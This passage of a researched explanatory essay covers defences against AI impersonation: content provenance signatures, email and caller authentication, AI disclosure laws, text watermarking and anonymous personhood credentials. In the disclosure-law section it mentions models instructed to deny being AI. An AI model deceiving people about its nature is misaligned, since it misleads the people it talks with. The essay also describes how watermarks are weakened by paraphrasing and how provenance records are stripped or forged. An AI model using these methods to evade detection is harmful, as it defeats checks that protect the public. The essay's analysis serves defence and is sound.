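Parties in different places must also happen at nearly the same time. If they all began at 2 p.m. local time, someone near a time-zone border could attend one, then drive across the border to another that started an hour later. The ink stamp would expose them only if they hadn't removed it. Holding the parties by video would save everyone the journey, but Borge and colleagues consider this less secure because organisers would have to check that each video was live and not recorded. AI has since made the problem worse, because one operator could now appear as many different people.

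Ford and Strauss expected a party to cost about as much per person as an election, which a UN study had put at $1 to $3 per voter in developed countries and $4 to $8 in stable countries with less experience of elections. Their estimate leaves out the attendees' time. If a party takes two hours and people value their time at $15 an hour, each attendee gives up time worth $30, which is ten times an organising cost of $3 per person.

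An attacker who paid 1,000 people $30 each to attend a party and hand over their certificates would spend $30,000, and would have to spend it again the next year. Solver services charge at most $5 for 1,000 CAPTCHAs. People can still sell their certificates, but buying them in bulk is far more expensive than buying CAPTCHA solutions.

These figures are estimates, and the idea has had little use in practice. C4DT is the digital trust centre at EPFL, the Swiss university where Borge and colleagues worked. Its project page, *Proof-of-Personhood*, lists the centre's support as inactive.

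Anyone in hospital, in prison or at work on the day of the party has to wait until the next one for a certificate. Borge and colleagues suggest that small local groups could meet every few months, which would shorten the wait but require everyone to attend more often. Organisers could visit people who can't leave home, but each visit would need its own organisers and observers at the same hour as the party, so it would cost far more per person.

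Ford and Strauss propose that sites still admit people without certificates but restrict what they can do, for example by limiting how often they post or not letting them vote. A housebound patient could then join the illness forum, but with fewer rights than members who were well enough to attend a party.

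## Can a digital signature show where a recording or message came from?

A digital signature can help show where a news photograph came from because it travels with the picture, and anyone can check it without contacting the signer. The main standard for signing pictures, video and sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Provenance is a record of where a piece of content came from and how it was changed, and C2PA calls its signed version of that record a Content Credential.

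### From the camera to the newspaper

Suppose a press photographer takes a still picture of the minister accepting the envelope. If every device and program along the way supports the standard, the process that C2PA describes would go like this:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture. It also writes a set of statements, called assertions, such as its own model and the action "created".
2. The camera signs the hash and the statements with its secret key and stores the result inside the picture file.
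3. The photographer crops the picture in an editing program. The program checks the camera's record and then adds a second one, which lists the crop, refers back to the camera's record and gives the hash of the cropped picture. The program signs this record with its own key.
4. The newspaper's picture desk brightens the shadows, and its software adds a third record in the same way.
5. A reader's software recomputes the hash of the published picture, compares it with the hash in the newest record, and checks the signature. It also checks whether the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list.

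The signatures belong to the camera and the programs, not to the photographer. C2PA left personal identity out of the core standard to protect privacy, although extensions let a photographer or a newspaper add a name.

The reader can match only the newest record to the picture, so they mostly have to trust whoever signed last. The file doesn't usually contain the uncropped original, so the reader's software can't check the camera's hash and has to rely on the editing program's note that the original passed the check. If the photographer had cropped the picture in an older program that ignores the standard, the camera's hash would no longer match. The picture desk could still sign the result, but under C2PA's rules it would then be vouching for the crop as well.

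### Changed pictures and missing records

Suppose someone alters the published picture so that the envelope becomes a bundle of banknotes. Changing even one pixel breaks the match with the record, and the forger can't sign a new matching record without the newspaper's key. The forger can sign with a different key, but that key won't have a certificate from a listed authority. An editing program from a trusted company would produce a valid signature, but it should also list the alteration.

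The easiest way to get around the record is to delete it, which C2PA does not prevent. Records are also often lost when nobody intends to deceive. When social media sites make smaller copies of uploaded pictures, software that doesn't support the standard drops the record. Taking a screenshot also removes it. The Decoder found that a video from OpenAI's Sora kept its record when saved with the download button but lost it when saved with a right-click.

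A publisher can prepare for this by storing a copy of the record online and hiding an identifying number in the picture as an invisible watermark. Software that finds the number can fetch the record. If there is no watermark, the software can search by fingerprint, a rough summary of the picture that stays much the same after resizing. Two different pictures can have similar fingerprints, so C2PA (2025) recommends that a person review the matches. A resized copy won't match the exact hash in the recovered record, so the viewer still has to compare the copy with the original, or with the thumbnail that some records include.

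A missing record is only weak evidence that a picture is fake when few genuine pictures have one. C2PA's answer to whether people should distrust media without a record begins with "Maybe". Suppose a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake, and no fake has a valid record. If 5% of genuine pictures have one, a picture without a record has a 51% chance of being fake. If 95% of genuine pictures have one, the chance rises to 95%. But if websites then delete two-thirds of those records, it falls to 59%.

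### Leaked keys, wrong dates and expired records

Anyone who obtains a trusted signing key can sign a fake. The authority that issued the key's certificate should then revoke it, and viewers' software should reject it. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that this process often fails in practice.

In their main example, the photographer Adam Horshack showed how to make a Nikon Z6 III camera sign an AI-generated image without a stolen key. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. When Golaszewski and colleagues later checked such an image, Adobe's tool reported a valid signature and another, Verifieddit, reported an invalid one. Neither tool showed that the certificate had been revoked, although C2PA had approved both.

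C2PA made revocation checks optional to protect viewers' privacy. The standard check is to ask the issuer about a particular certificate, which reveals something about what the viewer is looking at. Golaszewski and colleagues point out that viewers' software could instead download a list of all revoked certificates, which would reveal less, but C2PA's rules forbid such lists.

Newer devices have had problems too. *C2PA Cameras Do Not Survive Contact With Reality* (Buchanan, August 2026) includes an AI-generated image that a public checking tool accepted as an unedited photograph from Google's Pixel Camera app, which has C2PA's highest security rating.

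After someone steals a signing key, viewers need to know which pictures the owner signed before the theft. An independent timestamp is meant to show this, but nothing in the signed data refers to the timestamp, so Golaszewski and colleagues could replace it without any warning from the checking tools. They could also change the location in a picture from a Pixel 10 Pro, because the hash doesn't cover the location. Google presumably left it out so that photographers could remove it later. A valid signature therefore shows only that the parts of the file covered by the hash haven't changed.

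Genuine records can also start to fail the check. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file. A record without a trusted timestamp becomes invalid when its certificate expires. C2PA lets publishers add a timestamp after signing, but only before the certificate expires. This step is easy to forget, which matters for election records because US law requires officials to keep them for 22 months.

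Most of these faults are in C2PA's rules and in particular products, not in the mathematics of signatures, so C2PA and its members could fix them, and they have fixed some. Version 2.3 of the standard and the Pixel 10 Pro include several of the researchers' suggestions, but version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of the remaining concerns. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on the system yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. That seems right when the record would be the only evidence, but a newspaper that also knows the photographer loses little by checking the record.

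### A signed photograph of a screen

Someone could display an AI-generated picture of the minister on a good monitor and photograph it with a perfectly secure camera. The record would be valid because a real camera did take the photograph.

Sony tries to prevent this by measuring depth. According to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, its cameras can record whether the subject was three-dimensional or a flat image on a screen. This would reveal that the camera had filmed a monitor, but not that an actor was playing the minister.

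Apple introduced a different system, Reference Image, with the iPhone 18 Pro in September 2026. C2PA cameras usually sign a picture after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the phone can swap the picture before it is signed. With Reference Image, each image sensor creates its own secret key in the factory and signs the raw pixels before any other part of the phone can change them (Apple, 2026). If the photographer later wants to publish the picture, Apple's servers check the signature, turn the raw data into a viewable image and sign the result.

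Apple's signed time tokens also show the earliest and latest times the picture could have been taken. The phone fetches a token from Apple every 15 minutes on average and includes the latest one in the signed data, so the picture can't be older than that token. After taking the picture, the phone gets a second token, which sets the latest possible time. If the tokens date from 2:00 and 2:12, the photographer took the picture between those times. If the phone has no signal for two days, the window would be about two days.

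Every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature, so outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. That could protect someone who films police violence. Apple can still revoke the pictures from a compromised sensor without naming the photographer. The photographer can edit the ordinary version freely, and viewers can compare it with the Reference Image. Viewers don't have to rely on a chain of editing programs, but they do have to trust Apple's sensor and servers.

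It's unclear whether Apple can detect a photograph of a screen. Its servers look for signs that the data didn't come from a genuine sensor, but a photograph of a screen does come from one. Gregory notes in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026) that Apple's technical paper doesn't specify whether the checks cover this. Gregory has campaigned for such cameras for over a decade and welcomes the system overall. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that software developers raised the same objection.

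A valid record shows who signed the file and that the parts it covers haven't changed since. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that such a record can't reveal events that nobody recorded or show that the scene is true.

### Adoption by cameras, phones and platforms

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with Content Credentials, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues, lists several others, including Nikon's Z6 III, Canon's EOS R1 and Google's Pixel 10 phone. In December 2026, Sony opened its service to individual photographers, who need a paid licence, Stout reports in *Sony Camera Verify now widely available*. Sony's system covers still pictures but not video. Apple's system works only with the main camera of its two most expensive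 new models, and only when the owner turns it on.

Most genuine pictures therefore still have no signed record from the camera. This may change, because a California law will require cameras and phones made for sale in the state from 2028 to offer one.

Platforms have been less reliable than camera makers. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five had promised to label such content, but Indicator reported in October 2025 that they correctly labelled only 169 posts (33%). The Washington Post uploaded an AI video to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that it was AI-generated, in a description that viewers had to open, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database.

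Indicator repeated its audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but the results were inconsistent. One reason is that companies don't all use the same kind of record. Meta's image generator writes its record in an older format that carries no signature, while Google and OpenAI use C2PA. IPTC, the news industry body that maintains the older format, notes that Instagram recognised some of Meta's images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not.

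These audits measured whether platforms label AI content, not whether they keep a news photograph's record. A platform can read a record, add its own label and then delete the record, or it can keep the record and show users nothing. To find out what happens to genuine pictures, researchers would have to upload signed photographs from several cameras, download them again and check the records.

### How records affect trust

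Provenance records are useful only if people interpret them correctly. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 595 people in the US and Britain. Provenance information often made people doubt deceptive pictures, especially when it showed that a picture combined several images. But when the information was incomplete or invalid, some people also stopped believing honest pictures, because they tended to take a problem with the record as evidence against the picture.

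*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) cites a similar conclusion from NIST, that people trust authentic content less when its record is falsified or incomplete than when it has no record. NIST's conclusion may rest on the same experiment, so it shouldn't count as separate evidence. Most people in 2023 had also never seen a provenance label, and people who see them every day may learn that a broken record usually means a website resized the picture. Still, incomplete records are common enough that even a small effect would matter.

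An attacker could exploit this. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, which make genuine content look synthetic or synthetic content look genuine. For example, the minister's supporters could use an AI tool to retouch a patch of wallpaper in the real photograph and post the result. The tool would accurately record an AI edit, and a platform might label the whole picture as AI. The minister could then cite the label as proof that the picture is fake.

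Young and colleagues recommend showing viewers which part of a picture has changed, ideally next to a small copy of the original. They also want public tools to show only results that are very likely to be right and leave weaker evidence to specialists. This would prevent some false alarms, but viewers would more often get no result.

### Signed email

Signatures can also cover live or nearly live communication. C2PA added support for live video streams in December 2025, so broadcasters can sign video as they transmit it. Email providers and phone companies have used signatures for much longer, mainly to stop people from faking an email address or phone number.

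Most large email providers use a system called DKIM. When an employee of example.com sends a message, the company's mail server signs the text and some of the headers, such as the subject line. The recipient's mail server looks up the public key that example.com publishes in the internet's domain name system and uses it to check the signature.

DKIM alone doesn't stop a fraudster from signing a message with the key for one domain while displaying an address at another. A second system, DMARC, checks that the domain in the displayed address matches the one the server authenticated. A domain's owner can ask email providers to reject messages that fail this check. In 2024, Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use both systems.

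A message that passes the check came through a server authorised to send mail for that domain, so an accountant who receives a payment request from the finance chief's address can be fairly sure that no outsider just typed that address into the sender field. But the accountant may not notice if a request comes from examp1e.com, with the numeral 1 in place of the letter l. A fraudster who owns that lookalike domain can sign its mail correctly. And if a fraudster has broken into the finance chief's mailbox, the company's own server will sign the fraudulent request.

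Some companies give each employee a separate signing key, using a system such as S/MIME. This narrows the source from the whole domain to one person's key, which helps if another employee is the fraudster. Anyone who controls the finance chief's laptop may still be able to sign with the chief's key. None of these signatures shows whether a person or a language model wrote the message.

Email signatures, like picture records, can break for innocent reasons. A mailing list that adds a line to the bottom of each message changes the signed text, so the original signature no longer matches.

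### Caller numbers

Phone networks traditionally let the caller's equipment supply the number shown on the recipient's screen, so fraudsters could display a bank's number. The US and Canada now require phone companies to use a system called STIR/SHAKEN on the parts of their networks that run on internet technology. The caller's phone company signs a short message containing the calling number, the number called and the time, and the recipient's company checks this message before the phone rings. Because the message includes the number called and the time, a fraudster can't reuse it for another call.

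The caller's company also rates how much it knows.

| Rating | What the caller's phone company vouches for |
|---|---|
| A (full) | It knows the customer, and the customer has the right to use this number |
| B (partial) | It knows the customer, but not whether the customer has the right to use this number |
| C (gateway) | It knows only where the call entered its network |

These ratings depend on the phone company being honest and careful. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire got calls in which an AI clone of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. The calls displayed the number of a local political figure who had nothing to do with them. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls onto the phone network, had given them an A rating. It later agreed to pay a $1 million penalty to the US communications regulator.

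Even a correct A rating does not verify the voice. Suppose the mother gets a call from her daughter's number, and her phone marks the number as verified. If the rating is right, the call came from the daughter's phone line. That is useful evidence, but a call from a thief with the daughter's phone would get the same mark, and so would a call from a criminal who had moved her number to another SIM card.

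The emergency scam can work without the daughter's number, because the caller can say that she broke her phone in the accident and borrowed one. A fraudster who rents a number legally can get an A rating for it, and the mother may wrongly take the mark as a sign that the caller is honest. A genuine call may also arrive without a mark if it passes through older equipment that can't carry the signed message.

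### Verified calls and meetings

Some phone companies can display a business's name and logo along with its number, after checking that the business has the right to use them. The British bank Monzo goes further by showing customers in its app whether it is on the phone with them. Like a call-back, this gives the customer a second channel, and a fraudster who has only copied the bank's number can't change what the app shows. The app confirms that the call is from the bank, but not who is speaking, whether they are honest, or whether the voice belongs to a person or to a voice agent that the bank runs.

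Private messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp offer another check. Each conversation has a code derived from both people's public keys, and two friends can compare codes when they meet. If the codes match, nobody is intercepting their messages. If the code later changes, one of them has changed keys, often because of a new phone. The check ties the conversation to the friends' devices, so it doesn't show who is holding them.

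Video meetings usually rely on accounts. A guest can often join under any name, but a company can require everyone to log in with a work account. That rule would stop an outsider who had copied the finance chief's face, as the fraudsters did in the Arup case, unless the outsider had also stolen a login. It's an easy and worthwhile precaution for routine meetings. Some services now add a "verified human" badge, though who checked the person is a separate question.

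A login doesn't authenticate the face or voice that follows it, because an impostor can inject synthetic video and sound into a meeting, just as they can into a remote identity check. Encryption protects fake video and sound in transit just as well as it protects the real thing. Signing the sound inside the microphone would stop software from substituting a cloned voice later, but an impostor could still play the cloned voice through a loudspeaker next to the microphone.

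## Should machines have to declare themselves?

Signatures put the burden of proof on honest people, who must sign their pictures, calls and messages if they want strangers to believe them. Lawmakers could instead require AI systems to identify themselves. If every system did so reliably, anything without such a disclosure would come from a person, and nobody would have to prove they were human.

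### Red flags and counterfeit people

In 1865 the British Parliament required a person with a red flag to walk in front of every motor vehicle. Walsh (2015), a computer scientist, proposed a similar warning for AI in *Turing's Red Flag*. He argued that people would increasingly mistake machines for humans and could be harmed as a result, for instance by obeying a machine that impersonated someone they trusted or by falling in love with one. He also argued that a new technology is most dangerous while society is still adjusting to it, so the public should have a warning at least until society has adjusted.

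The proposed law would require developers to design autonomous systems that people are unlikely to mistake for anything else, and require each system to identify itself at the start of every interaction. The first requirement rules out deliberate imitation. Walsh compares it to a California law requiring toy guns displayed in public to be clear or brightly coloured, so that police don't mistake them for real ones. The second reduces accidental confusion, including between machines. For example, someone who sends a bot to negotiate for a car would want the dealer to identify itself if it is also a bot.

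Walsh accepted that the law would have drawbacks. A robot that passed for human might be a better companion for an elderly person. It was also unclear which computer-generated text the law should cover, since readers may not care whether a computer compiled a weather map but may want to know whether one wrote a match report. Walsh also allowed that society might repeal the law once AI became normal, as Parliament repealed the red flag law after three decades. Repeal now seems premature, because although chatbots have become normal, frequent users were no better than others at recognising them in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

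*Montreal AI Ethics Institute's Response to Scotland's AI Strategy* (2020) applied Walsh's idea to Google Duplex, an assistant that booked restaurant tables by phone and imitated the small hesitations of human speech. If a real customer wanted the table, the restaurant lost nothing, but its employee didn't know that the caller was a machine. Anyone who objects to Duplex must think that people are owed that information even when nobody is cheating them.

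The philosopher Daniel Dennett went further in a 2023 essay in *The Atlantic*, calling for a ban on what he termed counterfeit people. His argument, pieced together from the passages in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* and a later interview, is roughly this:

1. AI lets anybody make fake people who pass for real online.
2. Contracts, markets and free societies depend on people being able to judge one another's claims and hold one another to their obligations.
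3. People can't do this if they don't know which of the others are real.
4. The law already punishes counterfeiting money severely, because fake notes undermine trust in real ones.
5. It should therefore punish those who create counterfeit people, and those who pass them on.

The Turing tests support the first premise for short written chats. The third is less secure, because people can still rely on colleagues and institutions they already know. Philosophical Disquisitions, a philosophy blog, points out that the comparison with money can't support the whole argument, because Dennett moves from a loss of trust to a loss of freedom. In *Counterfeit digital persons*, Schliesser (2023) calls Dennett's essay alarmist. That fairly describes the claim that counterfeit people are the most dangerous artifacts in human history, but the argument would still hold if they were only very harmful.

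Another weakness of the comparison is that a forged banknote has almost no honest use, whereas the same synthetic voice can be used to read an audiobook or to impersonate somebody's daughter. Walsh's second rule seems the better starting point because a duty to disclose synthetic voices would still allow the audiobook, while a ban on making convincing ones would stop both uses.

### People who won't comply

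The obvious objection to disclosure laws is that people who use AI to deceive will not obey them. A fine for an undeclared chatbot would do little to deter a syndicate that already commits fraud and human trafficking.

In the interview quoted by jmason.ie (2026), Dennett conceded that a ban "won't be perfect" but thought stiff penalties would still help. They could help even if scammers ignore the law, because scammers often rely on companies that obey it. The workers in the romance-baiting compounds, for example, used ChatGPT every day. A legislature can require such companies to mark their models' output, whether or not customers want the mark, and require platforms to look for the marks and label marked content. If undeclared use is itself an offence, a platform or prosecutor can act before anyone has lost money.

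This reply is strongest where a company controls the model. Even there, a spoken or written disclosure is easy to suppress, since one sentence in the instructions was enough to keep models denying that they were AI. A mark in the output is harder to suppress because the company adds it. If the deceiver runs the model on their own computer, the company controls neither the disclosure nor the mark.

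Disclosure rules can also make the machines that break them more convincing. Suppose an online marketplace has 1,000 accounts, 600 belonging to people and 400 to machines. If 300 of the machines declare themselves, only 100 of the remaining 700 accounts are machines, so the chance that an undeclared account is a machine falls from 40% to 14%. Buyers would be right to trust undeclared accounts more, but that trust would extend to the 100 machines that broke the rule.

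### The law in Europe, California and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. It separates providers, who supply AI systems, from deployers, who use them. As Reed Smith, a law firm, summarises it, the article covers AI that interacts with people, synthetic content, systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits, and deepfakes and text on matters of public interest. Three of its duties bear on impersonation:

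- Providers must design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
- Providers must mark synthetic sound, images, video and text so that software can detect it.
- Deployers must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

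The first duty resembles the second part of Walsh's law, except that it protects only people, not their bots. The Act has no general equivalent of the first part, so a developer may make a machine sound exactly like a person as long as people learn what it is.

Shortly before the deadline, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers four more months to mark output from systems already on the market. That period ended on 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Steptoe. The extension didn't apply to the duty to tell people they are talking to a machine.

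A code of practice describes how companies can comply. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) calls it voluntary. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that they comply with the Act, but it has a practical advantage. The Commission promised in *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026) that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code.

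Companies that ignore the duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026) reported that the EU's AI Office had not taken action against any company by late August. The marking duty has applied to older systems for only a few days, so it's too early to judge how strictly regulators will enforce it.

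California has several narrower laws. Its bot disclosure law, in force since 2019, forbids using an undeclared bot to mislead Californians about its artificial identity, but only when the purpose is to sell them something or influence their vote. A second law, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable user might think it was human.

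California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. It requires providers with more than a million monthly users to put hidden marks in AI-generated images, video and sound, and to offer the public a free tool that detects them. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. CREATe, a copyright research centre in Glasgow, describes the Act as very similar to the European rule. Unlike Article 50, however, it doesn't cover text, which is a large difference for anyone who meets strangers that way. A duty to show users such provenance data is due to apply to large platforms in 2027.

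China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, put more of the work on platforms. AI services must add hidden labels to their files and, where content could mislead the public, visible ones too. Platforms must then check uploads. If a platform finds a hidden label, it tells viewers that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares AI use, it describes the content as possibly AI-generated. If it has neither a label nor a declaration but detects traces of AI, it describes the content as suspected of being AI-generated. This last step could catch people who don't comply, but when the detection is wrong, the platform publicly casts suspicion on work made without AI.

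### How a text watermark works

A picture file can hold a hidden label, but text pasted into a chat window carries only its words, so a text watermark has to be a pattern in the choice of words. The simplest well-known method, which researchers at the University of Maryland published in 2023, uses a "green list".

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each choice, the software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" tokens and the rest. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. Each token gets a new list, so no word is always favoured, and a reader notices nothing. Anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count the green tokens in the text.

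A person who doesn't know the lists will choose green tokens only as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far a text departs from that:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens, g is the number of green ones, and γ is the share expected by chance. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green tokens, and the bottom is the typical size of random variation (the standard deviation). If half of all tokens are green, a person writing 200 tokens will use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. A text with 140 has a surplus of 40, so z is 40 divided by 7.07, or about 5.7.

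The table applies the formula to three texts in which 70% of the tokens are green.

| Tokens | Green tokens | z | Human texts with at least as many green tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 1.8 | 1 in 17 |
| 100 | 70 | 4.0 | 1 in 25,000 |
| 200 | 140 | 5.7 | Fewer than 1 in 100 million |

A short chat message has about 20 tokens, which is too few to identify it with confidence, even though its watermark is as strong as in the longer texts. But ten of these messages from the same account provide as much evidence as one text of 200 tokens. A dating site that stores a week of conversation could therefore detect a chatbot that the recipient of a single message could not.

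### Watermarks in use

Google's SynthID puts watermarks in text, images, sound and video. In the text version, which differs slightly from a green list, the model draws several candidates for the next token as usual, and the key determines which one wins a knockout tournament. The choice is still effectively random, so the watermark need not make any word more common overall. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), Claude uses a version of this method, which belongs to a family that goes back to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. When Google gave some Gemini users watermarked answers, it found no significant difference in their ratings.

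The key affects the text only when the model has more than one plausible next word. After "The weather today was cold and", the candidates might include "overcast" and "grey". After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", they will all be "Mathematica", so the tournament leaves no signal. Code and factual text give the model fewer choices, so their watermarks are weaker. *TTMark* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) improved detection in such predictable text by marking pairs of neighbouring tokens together, but a pair carries no signal if both tokens are certain.

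Anthropic applies its text watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it to one region. OpenAI has been more cautious. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reported in October that customers who build on OpenAI's models could opt in to text watermarking, and that OpenAI would mark text from ChatGPT within the EU in the following weeks. OpenAI already used SynthID for images and sound. *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that a watermark can survive a screenshot that would remove a C2PA record, though the watermark holds less information.

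The public can check OpenAI's images and sound with a free tool, but checking text is harder. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, its text detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, news media and researchers. OpenAI is also limiting access to its text detector at first, starting with researchers. On the day the transition period ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule* that Aaronson was "gratified" that the EU law had passed but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools. One reason to restrict access is that a swindler with unlimited use of a detector could keep changing a message until it passed. But the operator of the illness forum can't act on a mark they can't read. Even with access, the operator would need to consult each company's detector, because each company has its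 own key.

A detected watermark doesn't show that a machine had the ideas, or even that it wrote the first draft. Suppose a patient writes about her symptoms in Polish and asks Claude to translate the post for an English-language forum. Claude chooses every word of the translation, so the post carries as strong a watermark as one a bot invented. Proofreading leaves a much weaker watermark, because most of the words are still the writer's. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers could mark their own writing as AI-processed by having Claude tidy it up.

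### Rewriting

Editing weakens a watermark by replacing marked tokens and by changing the context the detector needs to recreate the lists for the tokens that follow. Suppose someone replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens in the green-list example, scattered through the text. A token still counts as evidence only if it and the preceding token both survive, which is true of about 56% of them (0.75 times 0.75). On average, z falls from 5.7 to about 3.2. If each list depends on the four preceding tokens, only 24% still count and z falls to 1.3. Using fewer preceding tokens makes the watermark more durable, but also makes it easier for an outsider to work out the lists and forge it.

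OpenAI's own figures show a similar drop. Rijo reports that when its detector is set to mistakenly flag 1% of human-written passages, it catches about 80% of machine-written passages of 200 tokens, but only 17% after a quarter of the words are changed. Even the 80% is lower than in the example, where the detector would catch almost every passage at that setting. This is probably partly because real text contains many words for which the model has few plausible alternatives.

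People can also use software to do the rewriting. CREATe describes a tool whose developer says it can remove Claude's watermark, and a swindler could also ask an unmarked model to paraphrase the text. However, many deceivers won't bother as long as the platforms they use don't check. If OpenAI watermarked ChatGPT's output, the scam workers who use it to translate their messages would send marked text whenever they pasted the translation unchanged.

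### When no watermark is found

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machine. The software that runs the model usually adds the text watermark while choosing each token, so anyone who controls that software can switch the watermark off. Developers can try to train the model to produce the watermark itself, but further training may remove it. Article 50 also applies to open-source systems, but no law can add a watermark to copies that people have already downloaded, including copies of LLaMa-3.1-405B, one of the models that passed for human in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests.

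A text without a detectable watermark may come from an open-weight model, from a company that doesn't mark text, or from a model that does mark text but whose output was too short, too predictable or too heavily edited. Some older Claude models may also fail to mark text reliably when a developer changes the settings that control the randomness of their output. For similar reasons, OpenAI's public tool gives no firm result when it finds no signal in an image.

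Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts of 200 tokens, half from people and half from AI, and can check for the watermark of one company, whose model wrote 200 of the AI posts. With OpenAI's detection rates, the forum would catch about 160 of those 200. It would also wrongly flag about five human posts and three of the other AI posts. That leaves 495 human posts and 337 AI posts unflagged, so an unflagged post has a 41% chance of being AI-generated, down from 50% before the check. If users had changed a quarter of the words in the AI posts, the chance would be 48%.

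## How can people prove they are human without saying who they are?

The operator of the illness forum can't rely on AI accounts being labeled, because many never will be. Members will have to prove they are human without showing a passport.

Adler and colleagues proposed the personhood credential for cases like this. They define it by two requirements:

- An issuer gives each person at most one credential. The credential must also expire, or the issuer must check the holder again from time to time, so that a thief or buyer can't use it forever.
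- The holder has a different pseudonym at each site. The issuer can't trace what the holder does, and sites can't link one person's pseudonyms, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records.

The limit applies to each issuer separately, so one person may hold several credentials. If the forum accepts three issuers, a determined member could open three accounts. Adler and colleagues accept this because a single issuer would have too much power and three accounts are far fewer than a large campaign of fake accounts needs.

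The proposal assumes that AI can't pass for a person offline and can't forge the cryptography. The first limit offers less protection than it seems to, because the issuer doesn't have to meet the applicant. The issuer may accept a passport as evidence that the holder once went through an in-person check, and if it inspects the passport by webcam, that inspection is as vulnerable to synthetic video as any other remote check.

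The second assumption is that neither people nor AI systems can efficiently solve problems such as factoring very large numbers. The problem a forger would have to solve depends on how the credential works.

### Signing a message without seeing it

The oldest technique used for this is the blind signature, which the cryptographer David Chaum proposed in the 1980s for anonymous payments. It is like signing the outside of a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper, which copies the signature onto a page inside that the signer never sees.

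The small RSA key from the first section is enough to show the method. The public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the issuer's secret key is 7. Each step keeps only the remainder after dividing by 33. Suppose a patient, Nadia, wants a signature on the message 5.

1. Nadia picks a secret random number, called the blinding factor. Here it is 2. She cubes it to get 8 and multiplies her message by that. The result is 40, which leaves 7.
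2. She sends the 7 to the issuer, which checks that she is a person who hasn't already had her signature.
3. The issuer raises 7 to the 7th power and returns the remainder, 28.
4. Nadia divides 28 by her blinding factor and gets 14.
5. Anyone can now check the signature by cubing 14. The result is 2,744, which leaves 5, so 14 is a valid signature on her message.

The division works because cubing and raising to the 7th power undo each other. Nadia multiplied her message by 2 cubed, and the issuer's key turned 2 cubed back into 2, so 28 was twice the signature on 5.

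From Nadia, the issuer has seen only 7 and 28. Suppose it later gets hold of her message, 5, and the signature, 14, and wants to know whose they are. Its records show another customer, who sent 17 and got back 8. A blinding factor of 10 would explain that visit just as well, because 5 times 1,000 leaves a remainder of 17, and 14 times 10 leaves a remainder of 8. With a suitable blinding factor, Nadia's message and signature fit every visit in the records. More computing power wouldn't help the issuer, because the records don't contain the information needed to tell which visit was hers.

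Real systems sign a hash of the message. Without the hash, anyone could pick 14 at random, cube it and claim to have a signature on 5. Since the issuer can't read what it signs, what a signature means has to depend on which key the issuer used. For example, an issuer might use one key only for people it has checked this month and retire it at the end of the month.

### Spending tokens

Privacy Pass is a web standard built on this idea. According to Mozilla's *PACT*, it began in 2018 as a way to spare users of Tor, a network that hides people's internet addresses, from constant CAPTCHAs. In the current version, as Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) describes it, the user's software generates a random 32-byte number and gets a blind signature on it. The number and signature together form a token. When the user visits a site, the site checks the signature with the issuer's public key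 and refuses the token if its number is on the site's list of spent tokens.

Cryptographers call a value that exposes a second use without exposing the user a nullifier. In Privacy Pass, the random number does this job.

Apple uses Privacy Pass to let its customers into its private browsing service without recording who is visiting what, and the search engine Kagi uses it for private searches. Porcelli notes that on the open web, Privacy Pass issuers have vouched for a solved puzzle or a genuine device, but never for a person. An issuer that did check people could give each one, say, 100 tokens a month.

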